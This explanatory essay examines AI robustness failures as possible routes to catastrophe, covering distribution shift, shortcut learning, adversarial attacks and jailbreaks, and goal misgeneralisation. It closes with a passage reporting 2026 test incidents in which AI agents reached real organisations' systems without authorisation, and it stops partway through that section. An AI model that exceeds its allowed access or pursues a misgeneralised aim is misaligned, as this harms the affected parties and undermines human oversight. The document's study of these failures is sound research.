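# Robustness failures and adversarial attacks on AI systems as routes to catastrophe

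## Robustness, and the argument from brittle systems to catastrophe

In machine learning, robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when its inputs differ, by chance or by design, from those its developers trained and tested it on. Bridges and aircraft need to be robust too, but AI systems pose a special problem because nobody writes out the rules they follow. Developers supply examples, an automatic procedure fits a rule to them, and the system then applies that rule to inputs nobody has checked, failing badly on some of them. Researchers and legislators worry that such failures could end in disaster, but the system's fragility is only one of several steps in the argument for that conclusion.

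### What a test score measures

A spam filter shows how the method works. Its developers collect a large number of emails that people have labelled as spam or legitimate, and set some of them aside. They train the model on the rest, using a procedure that gradually adjusts the model's parameters (the internal numbers that turn an input into an output) to bring its answers closer to the human labels. They then test the model on the emails they set aside, called the held-out data, because a model can score well on its training emails simply by memorising them. If the filter sorts 99% of the held-out emails correctly, its developers can expect it to sort about 99% of further emails of the same kind correctly.

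The words "of the same kind" matter more than the number. The held-out emails came from the same mailboxes and months as the training emails, and the statistical guarantee covers only new emails from that source. It doesn't cover an email in a language missing from the collection, or one that a scammer writes next year. The filter may handle such emails well, but nobody can tell from the score. A difference between training data and later use (a distribution shift) can go unnoticed whether it is large or small.

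Even for emails from the same source, a careful test can miss rare failures because its sample is too small. If the filter makes no mistakes on 10,000 held-out emails, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. If a model fails on one input in a million, a test of 10,000 inputs has roughly a 1% chance of finding a failure. The developers would need about three million test inputs for a 95% chance of finding one.

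### Average case, worst case and the threat model

What the held-out score estimates is average-case error, the chance that the model errs on an input picked at random from some source. If f is the model, x an input, y the right answer and D the source, then

average-case error = the probability that f(x) ≠ y, for (x, y) picked at random from D.

Worst-case error allows someone to alter the input first. Let S(x) be the set of altered versions of x that still have y as their right answer and that lie within some agreed limit. Then

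worst-case error = the probability that f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ in S(x).

Worst-case error counts an input as a failure if the system misjudges even one version of it. This error can be much higher than the error on ordinary inputs. A filter that misjudges 1% of ordinary spam has a worst-case error of 100% on spam if every message has some rewording that gets through.

Whether a system counts as robust depends on what S(x) includes. S(x) needs limits, because a spammer who replaces his advertisement with a note about the weather gets past the filter but no longer has an advertisement. Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, what he knows, what he can change and what resources he has. The spammer wants the reader to click on a link. He does not know the filter's parameters, but he can open an account with the same email provider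 and see which of his messages arrive. He can change the wording but must keep the link, and he can send a few thousand trial messages. A filter that withstands him might fail at once against a rival who had stolen its parameters, so a claim that a system is robust means little without a description of the attacker.

### One failure in a million

Suppose a model handles a billion inputs a day and fails on one in a million, or 1,000 a day. If nobody is deliberately causing the failures and they have no common trigger, they will be scattered across different users and requests. Most will do little damage, and users' complaints will help the developers find and fix the faults. An analyst could estimate the daily number of serious harms by multiplying 1,000 by the share of failures that cause them, as an insurer does with car accidents.

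An attacker needs only one of those failing inputs. Blind guessing at odds of one in a million takes a million attempts on average, which would cost $1,000 at an illustrative price of a tenth of a cent per attempt. The attacker can then reuse the input at any time, as often as they like. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) use the same odds in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* to argue that an attacker who controls the conditions leading to a one-in-a-million failure may be able to trigger it every time. They conclude that accidental and adversarial risks need different methods of estimation. Accidental failures stay fairly stable once engineers have identified them, so past records give reasonable estimates, except for rare freak events. Past records are less useful for predicting attacks because attackers change their methods, and security engineers prefer to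 plan for the worst case.

The million attempts are a rough figure, because attackers seldom guess blindly. They can use the system's responses to judge whether they are getting closer. They can also search among strange inputs that no ordinary user would send. The daily rate does not include failures on those inputs, so a model with no recorded failures may still be easy to break.

Attackers also face other obstacles. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so an input that works once may not work every time. A developer who notices the trick can block it, and the attacker then has to search for another. The damage done in the meantime depends on how quickly someone notices and on what the model can do.

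### How large is catastrophic?

There is no agreed size for a catastrophe, but two published thresholds give figures. The first is in California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on developers of the largest general-purpose models. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

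OpenAI's own threshold is much higher. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the capabilities the company tracks and the safeguards they require, is concerned with "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. That is tens of times the Californian figure for people and more than a hundred times the figure for money. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used "catastrophic risk" for much the same thing, but it referred to "many individuals" instead of thousands and expressly included threats to human existence.

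OpenAI now uses both thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties, sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and warns that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently. The higher threshold, in the Preparedness Framework, could also change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting that framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

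So "catastrophe" can mean anything from a bad industrial accident to human extinction, and an argument that holds for the accident may not hold for extinction. It makes sense to test an argument against the lower threshold first, because a chain of events that cannot injure fifty people cannot injure thousands.

The Californian definition covers only single incidents, so a thousand unrelated deaths from a thousand unrelated errors would not count. The wording leaves unclear whether one trick repeated against a thousand systems is one incident or many. The definition also covers only three kinds of conduct by the model: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; and escaping the control of its developer or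 user. A medical model that misread scans in every hospital of a state would probably fall outside that list, even if it injured far more than fifty patients. The casualty figure is useful for this subject, but the list of conduct is too narrow.

### The argument in four premises

The argument from brittle systems to catastrophe runs as follows.

1. Deployed AI systems have inputs on which they fail badly.
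2. The world supplies such inputs, or attackers can find them at a cost they can bear.
3. Nobody catches or undoes the failure in time.
4. What the system then does or enables is large enough, or happens in enough places, to be catastrophic.

The conclusion does not follow if any one of these is missing. If a system had no bad failures, an attacker would have nothing to look for. If its failing inputs never arose in use and were too hard for anyone to find, they would not matter in practice. If a bank's software approves a fraudulent transfer but a clerk reverses it that afternoon, the failure is only a nuisance. And a photo application can mislabel dogs as muffins a million times a day, uncorrected, without hurting anyone.

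Laboratory results mostly concern the premises about whether a system fails and how hard the failure is to find. When researchers break a model's safeguards on nine requests out of ten, they learn a good deal about that model under that threat model, but not whether a monitor would have raised the alarm or whether the answers would have helped a criminal. Qi and colleagues describe a dispute about what such results show. Critics of jailbreak research (a jailbreak is an input that gets a user help the model's safeguards should block) object that a tricked model gives naive, impractical answers about bombs, so the attack endangers nobody. A security engineer can answer that the guardrail was supposed to hold and did not, and that it is better to study the break now than when the model knows more. Both can be right, because the critics are denying that the harm is large, while the engineer is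 asserting that the failure is real and easy to find.

Those who set the thresholds have had to address the later premises too. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if it meets five criteria. Three are plausibility, measurability and severity. The fourth is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that the same actor could not have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. The fifth is that the harm must be either immediate once it occurs or impossible to remedy by any feasible measure. California's legislators excluded risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form. On either view, a broken safeguard matters only to the extent that it gives someone a means they did not already have.

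Whether correction comes too late or fails today depends partly on current practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports the view of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries that growing numbers of misuse and malfunction incidents show prevention alone to be insufficient. The group therefore added a fourth main area of research, societal resilience, which means preparing institutions for failures that get through. It also states that developers are distributing models with considerable biological and chemical capabilities under safeguards that people can consistently circumvent. This strongly supports the premise that failures could do great harm, though the evidence of those capabilities is that models outscore PhD-level experts on some benchmarks, which doesn't establish that they could help someone make a weapon.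 The group also observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In those cases the problem is that developers did not use the methods, and better incentives would help as much as better science.

For accidents, it is reasonable to estimate the risk by assigning a probability to each premise and multiplying. To use invented figures, if a system fails a thousand times a day and monitoring catches 99% of the failures, ten remain. If one in ten thousand of those leads to a catastrophe, the expected rate is one catastrophe every thousand days. This calculation is misleading for attacks, because an attacker will look for an input that defeats both the model and the monitor, and will use it where it does the most damage. The same attack may defeat several safeguards that look independent in accident records.

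### Accident, attack and misuse

The input that makes a system fail can come from three sources, and the argument's premises look different for each. In an accident, the system errs on an input that nobody intended to cause a failure, such as fog, a new kind of invoice or an unusual patient. In an attack by an outsider, someone other than the user tampers with what the system reads or learns from, and the user is often the victim. In misuse, the user wants the harmful result, and the safeguard fails to block the request.

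Accidents, attacks by outsiders and misuse by the user differ most clearly in how likely they are to be corrected in time. Accident victims usually have good reason to complain. Users whose system an outsider has turned against them would also complain if they knew. Someone misusing a system will keep quiet because it is doing what he wants, so the developer has to detect the failure without his help.

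Researchers and funders have often treated accidents and attacks as separate problems. According to Qi and colleagues, "safety" has traditionally meant preventing a system from harming the world around it, mostly by accident, while "security" has meant protecting the system from hostile people. The US National Science Foundation excluded work on adversaries from a programme on safe learning systems, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded such work under a different programme. The separation makes some sense, because a measure can reduce accidents and still be useless against an attacker. Qi and colleagues object to critics who dismiss safety training altogether because jailbreaks defeat it. They cite image-recognition research in which a defence that attackers had already bypassed still made the model considerably more robust to ordinary image corruption.

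The line between attacks and accidents is not sharp. People feed provocative inputs to a chatbot out of boredom, as happened with Microsoft's Tay in 2016, and it is hard to say whether they count as attackers. An attack can also cause the same harm as an accident, because a hostile input and unusual weather may trigger the same flaw.

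## Distribution shift: failures on data unlike the training data

A held-out test measures how a system performs on new inputs from the same source as its training data, but few deployed systems receive inputs only from that source for long. Hospitals buy new scanners, ecologists put cameras in new forests, and people ask old questions in new words. These changes mainly support the first premise of the argument, that deployed systems have inputs on which they fail badly. They also lend some support to the second premise, because such inputs can arise in ordinary use, without an attacker.

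### Which part of the data changes

Statisticians describe a source of data by its joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of meeting the input x together with the right answer y. It splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

Covariate shift changes P(x), the distribution of inputs, but not P(y | x), the probability of each label given an input. Suppose a laboratory starts staining its tissue slides a deeper purple. A pathologist would give every slide the same diagnosis as before, but a model that looks for tumours now receives images that were rare in its training data. The new stain would not matter if the model had learned P(y | x) exactly for every possible slide, but trained models learn it only approximately, and least accurately where examples were scarce.

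Label shift changes P(y), how common each answer is, while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, suppose a model flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. When 5% of patients have pneumonia, 32% of those flagged have it. If an epidemic raises the share to 30%, 79% of those flagged have it. Doctors who learned to discount the model's flags when pneumonia was rare would now be wrong to do so, even though the disease looks the same as before.

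In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the correct answer for the same input changes. A lender's model may have learned that applicants with a certain income, debt and job nearly always repay. In a recession, many such applicants default. More data from before the recession would not help, because it reflects the old repayment rates.

Real changes usually mix the three. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten test datasets, sorts shifts more practically, by domain, which can mean a hospital, a camera, a region or a user. A model may be used on domains that were absent from its training, or on familiar domains in new proportions. New proportions can lower accuracy even when every kind of input is familiar. In one of the paper's examples, a model that classifies land use from satellite images is right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, so its overall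 accuracy would fall if a customer used it mostly on African images.

### Shortcuts

A model that does well on one hospital's slides can do badly on another's, often because it has learned a rule that nobody intended. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. They trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing. It had learned to classify by position, which predicted the right answer in the training pictures as well as shape did.

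Ordinary testing doesn't expose such a rule. Suppose a model must tell cows from camels, and in 95% of the training images the background matches the animal, with grass behind cows and sand behind camels. On test images from the same source, a rule based on the background scores 95%, while a rule based on the animal's shape, which the model reads only crudely, scores 80%. Anyone choosing by test score would therefore pick the background rule.

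Using both clues does not help either. If their errors are independent, the background is right and the shape wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of images, while the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. When the clues conflict, the background is right nearly five times as often as the shape, so a model that combines them as well as possible will give the same answers as one that uses the background alone.

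If the model is then used where the background agrees with the label in only 10% of cases, the background rule is right 10% of the time and the shape rule is still right 80% of the time. The shape rule would have been the better choice wherever the background agrees with the label less than 80% of the time, but the test data gave no indication that agreement would fall that low.

The best-documented medical case works in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals it had not seen. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that technicians place in the picture, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. To use invented figures, if a third of one hospital's scans show pneumonia and only 1% of another's do, a model that uses only the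 token will score most sick patients above most healthy ones. Researchers found the failure using real scans, and there is no report that it hurt a patient. A skin-lesion model similarly relied heavily on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous.

Shortcuts can be less visible than a metal token. Standard image networks rely on surface texture and make little use of overall shape, so they label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that collecting far more similar data does not remove the problem, because large datasets also show cows on grass.

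### Models that tie on the test

In the cow example, the training data favour the wrong rule. A good rule and a bad one can also fit the training data equally well, in which case the model learns one or the other by chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with equally good scores on held-out data.

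D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard epidemic model, in which β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. Case numbers initially grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine only that difference. The values β = 0.5 and D = 5 give a growth rate of 0.3 a day, and so do β = 0.35 and D = 20. Both pairs fit the first weeks perfectly, but the first predicts that 23% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second predicts 58%. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart.

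The same thing happens in large networks. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would be more accurate on the pixelated ones.

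Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease were identical except for the random start of their final training, yet their performance varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. This complicates certification. A hospital may test one trained copy on its own cameras and find that it works well, and the developer may then retrain on the same data by the same method and ship a copy that has the same test score but behaves differently on those cameras.

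### What happened to image models

Image classifiers can lose accuracy under even a very mild distribution shift. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new images by following the original procedure for ImageNet's test set. They used the same photo-sharing site, a similar period and the same labelling instructions for paid workers. Every model they tested did worse on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. They estimated that the drop equalled about five years of progress in the field.

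Tuning to the old test images over years of competition does not seem to explain the drop in accuracy. The newest models, tuned hardest, should then have lost most, but they lost slightly less, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest ones. The drop still matters because people do not find the new images harder. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, cite evidence that humans can score equally well on both sets.

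Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, damaged the pictures on purpose, though without aiming at any particular model. Their ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, snow, motion blur and sensor noise, at five levels of severity. For each kind they add up a model's error rates over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

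corruption error = (sum of the model's errors) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's errors).

ResNet-50's error rate on corrupted images averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's. On clean images it was only 55% of AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%), so corruption removed much of the newer network's relative advantage. Hendrycks and Dietterich found hardly any difference between the two networks in how steeply accuracy falls as images become more corrupted.

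Koh and colleagues built WILDS from changes that occur in actual use, rather than artificial ones such as simulated fog, and compared models' performance on data like and unlike the training data. The table shows five of the ten datasets.

| Task | What changes | Familiar data | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Naming animals in camera-trap photos (F1 score, out of 100) | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
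| Spotting toxic comments | Worst-served demographic group instead of the average | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Completing program code | New codebases | 75.4% | 67.9% |

The tumour task has only two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. At the new hospital, the model lost roughly half of its advantage over guessing. Where the data allowed it, the team also trained models on a mixture of old and new data. Those models did well on both, so the new cases were not inherently harder. Three training methods designed to cope with shifts did no better than ordinary training on most of the datasets. On toxic comments, the best of the three raised the worst group's score from 56% to 70%, still far below the average.

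Koh and colleagues picked datasets with large drops in performance, so these figures do not show how often shifts do damage, and treating them as typical of deployed AI would overstate the problem. They also list datasets in which real shifts caused no appreciable loss, including ones that test how well self-driving cars recognize objects in new locations and how well models classify the sentiment of restaurant reviews by new users.

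The damage from a shift is also often predictable. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After both axes were rescaled, the points fell close to a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models, performance on the original test set accounted for 99.6% of the variation in performance on a newer one. A developer who knows the line can predict how much accuracy a model will lose under the shift, and raising accuracy on familiar data also raises it on shifted data.

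The tumour slides did not fit this pattern, because models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can reverse the pattern, so that models with better test scores do worse after the shift. The pattern holds for many shifts, but a developer has to test models in the new setting to learn whether it holds there.

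### Training on more of the world

The first large improvement came in 2021 with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. To use it as a classifier, a developer lists the class names, and the model picks the one that best fits the image, without having been trained on any labelled examples.

Researchers measure the gain by asking how far a model lies above the line that ordinary models follow:

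effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − accuracy the line predicts from the ordinary score.

The line that Recht and colleagues fitted for the re-collected ImageNet test predicts that a model scoring 75% on the old images will score about 63% on the new ones. CLIP models lost about 6 points where ordinary models lost 12. A CLIP model scoring 75% on the old images would therefore score about 69% on the new ones. That is about 6 points above the line, and this difference is called effective robustness.

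Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training images explained nearly all of the gain in robustness, which many people had credited to the language. They found the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one model on the pictures with their captions and another on the same pictures with plain class labels. The model trained with captions was no more robust. They also checked the other possible explanations, including the size of the training set and the method of training, before reaching their conclusion. Captions helped only indirectly, by letting developers use varied pictures from the web without labelling them.

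If varied training data is what makes a model robust, the model should be less robust on data unlike anything in its training set, and this seems to be the case. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that the model was 88% accurate on a standard set of handwritten digits, worse than a very simple statistical method applied to the raw pixels. CLIP's training data contained almost no pictures like those digits. The developers wrote that CLIP does little to fix brittle generalisation and instead tries to avoid the problem by using a training set so large that, they hoped, nearly everything would resemble something in it. Adapting CLIP to ImageNet with labelled examples raised its score there by 9.2 points but removed almost all of the extra robustness, which matters because companies often adapt general models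 to their own data.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) adds that CLIP is not robust to artificial corruption, and that some of its success on natural shifts may come from test images that were also in its training data. CLIP's developers had looked for such overlap and found it rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points, but they could not check how many duplicates their detector missed.

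Work from 2026 also finds the weakness in newer models. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia and MaungMaung, 2026) tested CLIP and later models, including BLIP2 and SigLIP2, on naturally difficult pictures and on pictures carrying misleading text. CLIP models did markedly worse on some of these sets, and versions of CLIP hardened against attack were sometimes more vulnerable to natural difficulties. None of the models tested is a leading commercial assistant. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of models that handle both images and text, warns that models with strong scores on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images, charts or screenshots. According to *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), most existing tests examine whether a model sees a damaged picture correctly, and few examine whether it then reasons correctly about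 it.

### Language models and reworded problems

Language models face distribution shift whenever someone presents a familiar problem in an unfamiliar way. The best-known test of this is GSM-Symbolic, from 2024. According to *LPDS* (2026), its developers turned 100 primary-school word problems into templates, so that names and numbers can change while the steps of the solution stay the same. A model that has understood the problem should solve it equally well whether Sophie buys seven apples or Omar buys nine.

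In early tests, adding one clause cut accuracy by up to 65%, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), and in a related test, reordering the premises alone cut it by more than 30%. Later accounts disagree about how to describe the clauses added in GSM-Symbolic's variants. *LPDS* calls them irrelevant sentences, while *MathRobust-LV* (2025) describes them as extra steps of reasoning. Losing accuracy after an irrelevant sentence is a sign of brittleness, but an extra step makes the problem harder for anyone. All the newer models that *MathRobust-LV* tested still scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on the original problems.

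By 2026, simple rewording had mostly stopped causing failures in the strongest models. In August of that year, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* applied seven families of changes, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. Changes of format and phrasing had little effect on the stronger models, but the performance of GPT-4o mini, a small older model, collapsed as the surrounding context grew.

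*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to harder problems, taken from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two smaller open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost 47% and 53%. All the models did fairly well when words were replaced by others of similar meaning. The open-weight models did badly when the transformation distorted the syntax or encoded the text visually, and some scored zero on those tasks.

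Claude 4.6 Opus, a leading model at the time, lost 52%, about as much as the small models. The benchmark's charts mark refusals separately from failed answers, but the average doesn't show how much of the loss came from bad reasoning. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a model with high scores on ordinary tests will be robust. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition on explaining how models reason, also lists frontier models that lose accuracy on altered olympiad-style problems, but only as examples, so the list doesn't show how common such losses are.

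People rarely ask an assistant questions in distorted syntax, so they will seldom trigger this weakness by accident, but someone looking for failures can trigger it at will.

### Why nobody may notice

A failure does less harm if the system signals that its answer may be unreliable. Many classifiers report a confidence, but it comes from the same rule that produces the answer. The background indicated the right label 95% of the time in training, so the cow model would report 95% confidence in answers based on it. In the new setting, it would still report 95% confidence but be right only 10% of the time.

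A classifier can even become more confident on inputs unlike its training data. A typical classifier turns its scores into percentages that add up to 100 across the classes it was trained on, with no option for "none of these". In the simplest such model, which has two classes, the logarithm of the odds is proportional to an input's distance from the boundary between them. If the model is 90% confident at some distance, the odds there are 9 to 1. At twice that distance, the odds are 81 to 1, or 98.8% confidence, even if no training example was that far from the boundary.

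Developers can calibrate a model, which means adjusting its confidence so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The model may not stay calibrated when the data changes. D'Amour and colleagues compared two of their eye-disease models and found nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera used in training. The models' calibration differed markedly on a fifth type that was not used in training, and no check on the first four would have revealed the difference.

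People are better at recognizing when they don't know the answer, at least in one small study. The CLIP paper describes a test in which five people named the breed of cats and dogs in 3,669 photographs and could answer "I don't know". They averaged 54% without any examples and 76% after seeing one picture of each breed. Nearly all of the improvement came on photographs they had been unsure about, so they had known which answers not to trust. CLIP scored 93.5% on the same photographs, but high accuracy does not show that a model can tell when to abstain.

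Engineers try to supply the missing warning with detectors of unfamiliar inputs. One method is to train several copies of a model and treat disagreement among them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. D'Amour and colleagues cite evidence that averaging over such copies helps to detect unfamiliar inputs and to lower confidence on them, and their own results show why. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures but on 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed from odd angles and against random backgrounds.

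The same figures show that the method misses many errors. The two copies agreed on 49% of the ObjectNet pictures, but each was right on only 26%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%. Checking for disagreement would not catch those errors. BiT, a larger model trained on far more images, had 52% accuracy and 75% agreement, so its two copies also gave the same wrong answer on at least 23% of the pictures, nearly half of all its errors. A larger group of copies would probably catch more of these errors, but copies that learned the same shortcut will make the same mistake.

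False alarms are another difficulty. In a clinic where 1% of scans are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar scans and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones would raise 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones per 10,000 scans, and miss five unfamiliar scans. Staff may stop checking the alarms if about five in six are false. Unfamiliar inputs are also not always the dangerous ones. A model may read a scan from a new machine correctly but fail to recognize a cow on a beach, even if its training data included both cows and sand.

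The first premise is well supported for image models in specialised use, since a change as ordinary as a new hospital can make some models no more accurate than guessing. For the strongest language models, tests that reword the input now give the premise little support. Tests that use unusual encodings give it more, though the effect ranges from almost none to severe depending on the model. All these tests measure lost skill on inputs that nobody chose to be as hard as possible, and they do not check whether a system stays skilful while pursuing the wrong aim. They also count errors without measuring their consequences. For example, the tumour task scores small patches of tissue, so we cannot tell from a 23-point drop how many patients would receive a wrong diagnosis, whether a pathologist would correct it, or how many hospitals would be running the same model when the stain changed.

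## When skill carries over to a new setting but the aim does not

The models in the previous section became worse at their tasks when the data changed. A system that chooses actions can also fail while remaining skilful, by using its skill in the new setting for something its designers did not intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It bears on the argument's first premise, about bad failures, and its fourth, about the scale of the harm, because a skilful system may do more damage than a confused one.

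### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries out actions and a training procedure makes the actions that earn a reward more likely. In one of their games, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earns 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A computer generates many different levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising one sequence of moves.

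In the main experiment, the coin always lay next to a wall at the right-hand end of the training levels, and reaching it ended the level. The trained agent reliably reached the coin. The team then moved the coin to a random accessible place in each test level. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent could have been heading for the wall rather than just moving right. To test this, the team built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and passed through every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". The coin still had some influence, because the agent missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

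"Aim" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about desires. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, set out three conditions. In the new setting, the system must still be capable of the intended task, its behaviour must not fit that task, and its behaviour must fit some other task. Langosco and colleagues proposed a statistical version, which asks whether the agent's path is more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if it is following a rule with no goal:

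goal misgeneralisation = low reward, and P(path | some goal) > P(path | no goal).

In a test in a small grid world, the method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for an agent that went to the goal's old location, and about 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly requires too much computation in larger environments, so in practice researchers judge a system's aim by watching what it does.

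### Following the wrong guide

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, gaining points for each correct visit and losing points for each wrong one. In training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order and sometimes left partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left. In the test, the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept losing points, even though it could observe its own past rewards.

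When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. That agent had lost its competence, but this did little harm, since doing nothing or moving at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this game. The agent that followed the wrong partner scored far below zero because it navigated well enough to reach one wrong sphere after another.

Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that an incompetent system can cause only accidents, whereas a competent one with the wrong aim can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. Such outcomes are possible only if the wrong aim is harmful and the system has the means to pursue it. An agent that runs past a coin hurts nobody, while a car that loses its competence at speed can kill. Competent failures are also harder to notice, which bears on the third premise, that nobody catches the failure in time.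 An operator can see that a stuck agent is broken, but an agent that moves smoothly through a level looks as if it is working.

### Why training could not tell the two aims apart

Let R be the reward for reaching the coin and R′ an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. In CoinRun's training levels, the two always agree:

R = R′ on every training level, but R ≠ R′ on most test levels.

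The training procedure used only R, so an agent that sought the coin and one that ran to the right would have earned the same scores. This is shortcut learning in a system that acts. Moving right was apparently easier to learn than recognising a coin and going to it. The reward was correct, which distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from exploiting a faulty reward.

Language models can show the same pattern without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of exactly two unknowns before doing a sum. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The samples fitted both a rule of asking only for what it needed and a rule of always asking something first.

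The obvious remedy is to add training cases in which the two aims conflict. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. In a maze game, where the agent had learned to head for a corner instead of a piece of cheese, they had to scatter the cheese over quite a large area before the habit disappeared. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), describes an agent that learned to seek the coin without reward information from the new levels, though the agent kept learning on those levels. These remedies require either a designer who foresees how the aims might conflict or a chance for the agent to learn in the new setting.

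Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples show that it can happen but not how often. They found the agent that followed the wrong partner without trying to produce the failure, but it also operated in a simulated world.

### Agents that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several organisations reported that agents built on language models had attacked real computer systems during tests. These agents act through tools such as a code shell or a browser. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into machines on a simulated network and retrieve hidden information.

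Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it had set no limits on where they could look for the flag. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

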